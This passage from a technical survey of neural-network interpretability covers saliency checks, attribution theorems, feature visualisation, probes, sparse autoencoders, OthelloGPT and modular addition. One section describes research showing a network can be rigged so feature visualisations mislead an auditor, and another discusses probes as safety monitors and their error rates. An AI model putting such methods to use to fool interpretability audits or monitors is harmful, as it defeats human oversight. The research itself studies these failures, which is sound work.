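In a second experiment, networks were trained to memorise shuffled labels for their training images. These networks had learned no real connection between an image and its label, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

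The result for integrated gradients arises because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a "network" just outputs their weighted sum, with random weights 0.3, −1.2, 0.7 and −0.5, the attributions are 0, 0, 0.63 and −0.4. Other random weights would change the last two attributions but never the zeros, so a viewer who ignores the signs will see the outline of a bright bird on a dark background whatever the network has learned.

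Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails their test can't help anyone debug a model, because debugging depends on what the weights are. Guided backpropagation looked like a good explanation when people judged it by eye, and the problem appeared only when researchers altered the weights.

Passing is weaker evidence, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Later work found that failing isn't decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps marked the object that determined the label, and a random network gave visibly different maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons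 other than ignoring the weights. The 2018 results are therefore best read as findings about particular methods on particular tasks, not as a permanent ranking.

The idea behind the test has held up better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends random networks as a routine control for every interpretability method, including probes and methods that match a network to an algorithm. A finding should count only if it clearly exceeds what the same method finds in a random network. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained network, because each tests something different.

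### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a map that depends on the weights can mislead people. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are not safe in general.

The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

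Now suppose a user sees the attribution for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about what happens nearby, for example that raising the input raises the score, or that it lowers it. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that, for any rule the user might follow,

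specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. In their general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour they choose near the input, then change the function further away, where the baseline lies, to produce any attribution they want. ReLU networks can compute functions like these.

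The theorem doesn't rule out every way of finding out how a change to the input affects the output. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline, and all the usual methods work on linear models. A user can also run the network many times instead of using attribution. For example, the user may want to know whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives. Integrated gradients is also still correct about the quantity it defines. The attribution of 1 in the example correctly measures how far the score rose from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what a further change would do.

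The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image experiments tested single pixels, and people usually read a saliency map by region, so these results are weaker evidence about a claim such as "the network used the bird's head".

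*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. If income and savings nearly always rise together, two equally accurate networks may rely on them in opposite orders, and no single ranking can be right about both. This matters to a bank that retrains its network every month and wants the reasons it gives to stay the same. The theorem doesn't prevent a ranking from being faithful to one particular network.

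### Agreement and validity

Adebayo is also the last author of a 2026 proposal for what faithfulness should mean. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it relative to a stated family of interventions, which are changes to the input or to internal values, and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the change in output that the attribution predicts is within ξ of the change that actually occurs.
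- Validity: the network's training covered the altered states that those interventions produce.

The gradient tends to fail on agreement. For the refused applicant, it predicts that raising savings by 0.1 will add 0.16 to the score, which is exactly right. If income and savings both rise by 1, it predicts a gain of 2.1, but the score rises by 3.1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the same map is therefore faithful for small changes to savings but unfaithful for large changes to both income and savings. Specifying the interventions and the tolerance amounts to stating a question and how precise the answer must be, so agreement is close to a formal version of the question-relative standard.

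Methods that remove part of the input tend to fail on validity. If a tester covers a bird's head with a grey square and the score for "bird" falls, the cause may be the missing head or the grey square, which the network has never seen in training. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs deal with this by training the network on inputs with gaps. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in words hidden behind a special mask, so a mask is a familiar sign that a position holds no information. The attribution for a word is the output score with the word minus the score with the mask in its place.

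For one word at a time, this agrees with the network by construction, because the attribution is the measured effect. It doesn't guarantee agreement for several words at once. The validity condition also rules out many questions about networks not trained with masks, including most existing image classifiers. Their response to a grey square is still a fact about them, and it may matter to an engineer who expects dirt on a camera lens, but it's poor evidence about the role the bird's head plays in an ordinary photograph. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that meeting their conditions makes a whole model understandable, and a list of word scores doesn't describe any of the steps the network takes.

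### Images that excite one unit

Saliency maps explain a response to one image. Feature visualisation aims at something more general, namely what a given unit detects. If a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The search usually begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel to increase the bracketed expression. R is the regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains that without this penalty, extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns can produce high activations, and the result looks nothing like a photograph. A common choice for R is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

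The regulariser affects what the picture shows. For example, a unit might detect edges by computing the difference d between two neighbouring pixels, which range from 0 to 1. With no penalty, the best image has one black and one white pixel, so d = 1. With a penalty of d², the search maximises d − d² and stops at d = 0.5, a soft grey edge that activates the unit half as much as a sharp one.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah and Schubert, 2017) describes feature visualisations as "idealized examples of what the network is trying to find". It places the methods for producing them on a spectrum. Unregularised search is at one end and produces mostly noise. The intermediate methods are, in order, penalising fine detail, shifting and rotating the image during the search, and using a generator that has learned what real photographs look like. At the other end, researchers pick the photographs from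 a dataset that excite the unit most. More natural images are easier to recognise, but with a learned generator it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator. Photographs have a different weakness, since they also contain things that merely tend to occur alongside whatever excites the unit.

A single image can be accurate and still suggest the wrong hypothesis. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the image generated for a unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the search had to produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

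### When the image and the unit's behaviour come apart

An idealised example is useful only if the unit responds to real photographs for similar reasons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that it doesn't have to. They took a unit that responded to feathers in Inception-V1, an early image classifier, and added a circuit of six units, one of which distinguished real photographs from the artificial images that occur during feature visualisation. The circuit passed on the feather unit's response to photographs, but for artificial images it passed on the response of a different unit, which detected doughnuts. Its output therefore behaved as a feather detector on ordinary images, but the feature visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this for the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy from 69.1 to only 68.7 per cent. A company could in principle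 use this trick to mislead an auditor.

Their next experiment used an ordinary Inception-V1 that nobody had tampered with. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a generated cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. So the generated image and the photograph both excite the "cat" unit, but largely by different routes, which the final output alone would not have revealed.

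Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing the inputs at which a unit responds most and least, and how strongly, is not enough to predict its other responses. This can be true even when the unit is just a weighted sum of two inputs. Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1. The units 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so they have the same feature visualisation. At (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Like the theorem on attributions, this result concerns whether predictions are guaranteed to be correct. Researchers usually know more about a unit than its two extremes, and can test a guess on photographs.

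A feature visualisation is faithful to the unit's extreme response under a particular regulariser. Researchers can use it to learn what could excite the unit strongly and to form hypotheses, but not to establish what the unit detects in ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

### Whether the images help people

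On the usefulness standard, feature visualisations succeed if they help people predict a unit's response. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants predicted which of two photographs would excite a unit more. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing feature visualisations, and 92 per cent after seeing photographs that excited the unit. With no examples, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

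These numbers may overstate how informative both kinds of picture are. Participants also saw images that hardly excited the unit, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can sometimes use these to answer by elimination. If the weakly exciting images all show corn, the answer is probably the photograph without corn, and a participant can choose it without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version that removes this shortcut by showing a single strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent with feature visualisations and 73 per cent with photographs.

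A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether the images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. It showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which would excite the unit more. Participants chose correctly in 60 per cent of cases with no examples, 68 per cent with feature visualisations, and 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of examples, such as photographs. The experiment found no sign that optimised images have their supposed advantage of separating causes from things that merely occur alongside them.

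All of these results concern older feature visualisations, and newer methods make much more recognisable pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than maximising an activation. ResNet-50, the network the images were meant to depict, assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class images to the right class, compared with 21 to 29 per cent of those from two older methods. The 58 participants in a study also found VITAL's images easier to name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a method with a similar aim, meant to excite units strongly while keeping the images close to natural ones.

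A recognisable image can still be unfaithful to the network. VITAL's reference photographs for a class are random examples of that class, so parts of the image may come from the photographs and not from anything the unit responds to. For instance, every wolf in Ribeiro and colleagues' training set stood in snow, and an image that matched those photographs could contain snow even if the unit ignored it. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. They estimate those contributions with a saliency technique, so how well the weighting works depends on how accurate that technique is.

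## Probes and sparse autoencoders

Feature visualisation starts from a unit, but researchers often start from a property instead, such as whether a film review is positive. To test whether the network's activations contain it, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. Researchers who don't know which properties to look for often train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Both methods examine internal values, so unlike LIME they can distinguish networks that give identical outputs. But finding a property in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

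### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs and stores the activations h from one layer. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b, and leaves the network's own weights alone, to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label for the i-th of N inputs. An input adds 0.22 to the sum if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

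Suppose a version of the bank's network also receives the applicant's age, and one layer holds income, savings and age as three separate numbers. Later layers multiply income by savings and give age a weight of zero. A probe on the earlier layer can read age perfectly, but age can't affect any decision. An auditor who took the probe's accuracy as evidence of age discrimination would be wrong.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists have met the same problem. Category information can be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of it predicts how people categorise what they see. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features by strength. They treat a successful probe as support for a fairly weak claim, and require an intervention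 for strong ones.

### Sentiment in a random network

A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main axes of variation in these averages correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

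The correlations come from running many tests. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 such results. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which for 1,000 tests raises the required correlation to about 0.23. The researchers don't expect their correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

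The probe still succeeds after the correction because its success has a different cause. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, and the average of these vectors over a sentence keeps a trace of its words. From labelled examples, the probe can learn that the vector for "dreadful" goes with negative reviews. The network's activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the input words, and the network did nothing to infer it.

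The random-network test therefore suits probes better than a comparison with guessing. If k of B random networks give a probe at least as accurate as the trained network's, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, seven such cases would give 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant. The researchers applied the test to trained BERT with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, however, the middle layers passed the test, though no others did.

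This doesn't show that trained BERT ignores sentiment, because the probe was simple and used only averages, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. A third experiment shows more clearly what training adds. In the small language model Pythia-160m, the vectors for place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 before any further layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear in the final layers. Much of what a probe finds in the later layers can therefore come from the word vectors alone.

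### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

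z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation, z lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the dictionary had 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

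Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Three times the first plus four times the second reconstructs the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five times the third also reconstructs it exactly, but with a penalty of only 5λ, so the training objective favours that encoding. If the network had computed two separate properties with strengths 3 and 4, the autoencoder would represent them as a single different property, and the perfect reconstruction would not reveal the mistake.

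A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer's activations, and its idealised target is a layer whose activations really are sums of a few dictionary features. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the method works when activations have this structure. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

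### Readable features in random transformers

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether its features are readable. A language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, for example as "words about deadlines". A second run of the model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of them with random weights. They scored descriptions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In many settings, especially with the larger models, random and trained networks scored about the same. In a control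 that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. Readable features can therefore appear without training, though they seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector.

Contributors to a discussion thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quickly replied and mostly blamed the scoring. Many features respond to a single word, and "active on the word *span*" is an easy description to write and to check. The contributors also pointed out that Anthropic researchers had run a random-weights check on a one-layer model in 2023. Those researchers found many single-word features but could not make much sense of the others. One contributor was unsurprised because they thought autoencoders might pick up features of the data rather than of the model.

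Heap and colleagues' measurements support the point about single words. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words as an entropy, which is zero bits for a feature active on one word and three bits for a feature equally active on eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and they suggest that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple processing a random network does. "This feature is active on *span*" can be true of a random network, so we can't infer from a readable description that the network has learned something.

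Korznikov and colleagues extended the criticism by fixing parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Their strongest baseline kept each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal autoencoder.

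That baseline is less random than it sounds, because training could still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is a real drop but still surprisingly high.

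Other checks separate trained models from random ones more clearly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high readability scores on a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with human labels for what images contain, and its matching scores dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders. The share of variance explained is a poor guide, since *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found it about the same for trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70m.

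### From decodable to used

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, are one of three main ways to strengthen a claim based on a probe. They help detect when a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the property from the network. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" is always 2 and "run" is always 5, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so a probe that succeeds must be memorising words. If a probe gets 95 per cent on the real property and 90 per cent on the arbitrary labels, its success is only weak evidence that the network represents the property. But a control task can't show that the network uses the property.

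For that, a researcher can remove the property and watch the behaviour. If w is the direction the probe reads, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

In the bank's three-number layer, the age direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing it from a refused applicant's activations changes them from (1.6, 0.5, 0.4) to (1.6, 0.5, 0), and the score is still 0.8. The probe correctly detected age in the layer, but the unchanged score shows that the network doesn't use it.

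The third method, steering, adds a multiple of w instead of removing it. If the output changes as the researcher predicted, this is better evidence than the probe alone, but it can still mislead. Suppose the network never received age, the layer holds only income and savings, and older applicants tend to have more savings. A probe for age will then detect savings, along the direction (0, 1). Adding 0.125 along this direction raises the applicant's savings to 0.625 and turns the refusal into an approval. Someone might conclude that the network is more likely to approve applicants because they are older, although it has no information about age except through savings. The intervention shows that the direction affects the output, but not that "age" is the right label for it. To check the label, the researcher needs cases that break the usual link between age and savings, such as young applicants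 with large savings.

If removing the information a probe found changes nothing, that is not conclusive either. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate. The information may also exist in a second place that the probe didn't cover.

### The Othello network

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Even so, more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal.

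Li and colleagues used probes to recover the contents of each square from the activations. Their linear probes for black, white and empty had error rates above 20 per cent, while small neural networks used as probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. This raised the worry, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the probe rather than the transformer may have computed the board.

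Later researchers found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to that player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can read m but not the disc's colour, because no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that accuracy with the new labels rises from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last. The probe for each layer is a table of 512 × 192 weights, with one column for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares.

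Interventions gave stronger evidence. When researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different disc on one square, OthelloGPT predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, including boards that didn't match the moves it had been given. The predictions therefore depend on the information the probe reads.

Work from 2024 and 2025 found that OthelloGPT is messier than a program that keeps a board in memory, flips the right discs after each move and lists the legal replies. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron whose rule is roughly "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". This is often right, but it fails when D4 is empty, because then nothing on that stretch of the row is trapped and no disc there should flip. Other neurons respond to patterns that make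 one particular move legal, such as an empty C0 with D1 theirs and E2 mine.

Singh and colleagues fitted short decision trees to the neurons' activations. In layer 5, the trees captured 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. OthelloGPT's accuracy stayed high when the trees' outputs replaced these neurons in whole layers, but fell sharply when the neurons were removed. The researchers also switched off the neurons whose rules described one way for a move to be legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's average probability fell by 0.062 when it was legal in that way and by 0.031 when it was legal in another way. The rules are therefore part of the mechanism, but not all of it. Other researchers have found circuits that pass on changes of ownership without following such rules.

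### Is it false that OthelloGPT tracks the board?

On its weaker reading, "it tracks the board" means that some activations carry the state of each square and the network's predictions depend on them. This claim is true, and it is an abstraction because it leaves out how the network computes those states. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions support this reading, but adds that calling the representation a "world model" provides no further evidence of understanding.

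On the stronger reading, the network updates its board by a general procedure, as the tidy program would. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) comes closer to this reading when it credits the network with a hidden model of the game's rules as well as of the board. The local rules count against the tidy program because some of them make mistakes that other parts of the network have to correct. Being local is not enough to count against it, since any ordinary Othello program also runs as a long series of small checks, but those checks are always right together.

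So the tidy program is an idealised target, and its value depends on the question. It correctly predicts how the legal moves would change if a disc on D4 changed colour. It never predicts an illegal move, so it can't explain why OthelloGPT sometimes does. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability of an illegal move grows during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. Someone who wants to understand or repair those errors needs the local rules.

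Researchers can also test the idealisation directly. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. A model that only tracked the board would make the same predictions after each sequence. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work found that a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games fails this test. It predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random legal games does not have this problem. Saying that the championship version "tracks the board" therefore leaves out how the game reached its current position, which affects the model's predictions.

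This failure also limits what repeating the probe experiments can show. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them, which makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network. But as Cao and colleagues point out, a probe can decode the board almost perfectly from a model that still relies on memorised statistics about sequences.

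### Probes as monitors

A company that wants to detect dangerous requests or leaked personal data may not care how its model represents them, as long as the detector is accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 commercial example in which the interpretability company Goodfire worked with the Japanese company Rakuten on probes that use autoencoder features to detect personal information. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that recovered features are useful for detection in particular settings, despite doubts about what those features represent.

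Cao and colleagues' work on OthelloGPT is a small, recent test of the idea. Linear probes on the model's activations accurately separated legal from illegal moves. The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled violations and measures only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Its AUROC was 0.68, or 0.75 with features from the best of eight autoencoders. They leave causal claims to future work, so the detector is an incomplete account of how the network handles the rules. Its main weakness as a monitor is that it isn't accurate enough, since even at 0.75 it rates a legal move as more suspicious than an illegal one in a quarter of comparisons.

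The usefulness standard concerns accuracy under the conditions of use. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each triggers a quick second check, but not if each closes a customer's account.

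A monitor's mechanism matters when conditions change. A monitor meant to detect age that instead detects savings will work well on the bank's current customers but fail when wealthy students apply. Testing it on students would reveal the problem, if someone thought to do so. An engineer who knew that the monitor detected savings could predict the failure in advance.

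## The network that learned modular addition

Nobody has fully described what OthelloGPT computes, but researchers have come much closer with small transformers that learned modular addition. This kind of addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that adds modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17.

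The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It scores every candidate answer from 0 to 112 and chooses the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Adding by rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. Turn each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at 360° × ka/113, ignoring whole turns. With k = 14, 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself.
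2. Add the angles, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. Here 70.1° + 328.1° is 398.2°, the same direction as 38.2°. In cosines and sines, 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°.
3. Compare the result with each candidate c, by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The candidate 17 also sits at 38.2°, so it gets 1, the highest possible value.
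4. Do the same for a few other frequencies and add up the results.

With p for the modulus, the score is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In perfect arithmetic one would be enough, because no other candidate has exactly the same angle as 17. But some are very close. At frequency 14, the angles for 17 and 25 differ by only 3.2°, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn.

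| Candidate | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

With frequency 14 alone, an error of 0.002 in one score could change the answer. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong candidates are 33 and 1, and both score 2.41 below the correct answer. The margin is larger because candidates that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

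### Evidence from the weights and activations

If the network works this way, its internal values should rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Nanda and colleagues found such waves throughout the network. The vectors for the input numbers had a noticeable component at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the MLP to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation in activation.

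The results of interventions agreed with what the researchers had read from the weights. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss (its training measure of error), and removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers removed the ten patterns from the MLP's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

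The cosine formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are good evidence that the formula captures what produces the right answers. But the formula isn't an exact description of the network, since an exact description would have given the same loss.

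Examining the network's internals also changed the account of how it learned. The network soon memorised its training pairs but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do using only the five frequencies it ended up using, and this improved well before accuracy on new pairs did. The rotation mechanism formed gradually while that accuracy barely changed. The jump came later, as weight decay (a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights) removed what was left of the memorised solution.

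Researchers can't use the measure until they know the final mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to saved earlier versions. Nanda and colleagues could not predict in advance when the jump would come.

### Clock and pizza

The second step requires multiplication, which is awkward for a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Attention can multiply, because it scales one set of values by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value, which removes this multiplication. Both networks learned the task perfectly, but according to the paper, the first used the method above, called the clock algorithm, and the second used a different one, called the pizza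 algorithm.

The pizza algorithm works inside the circle instead of around its edge. On an ordinary clock face, take pairs of hours that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 7 and 11 (which make 18, or 6 after wrapping around). The midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has a line of its own, so a network can average the two positions and find which line the average is closest to. For this it needs only absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score at one frequency is

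|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums differ. In a pizza network with p = 113, the first factor for 50 + 54 would be only 0.014 at frequency 14, so the network would have to rely on other frequencies for the answer.

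Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network. The pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores, and the clock formula 75 per cent. With one circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right. The network with ordinary attention did not fail at particular differences. As with the two sorting networks, predicting the errors of a damaged network requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

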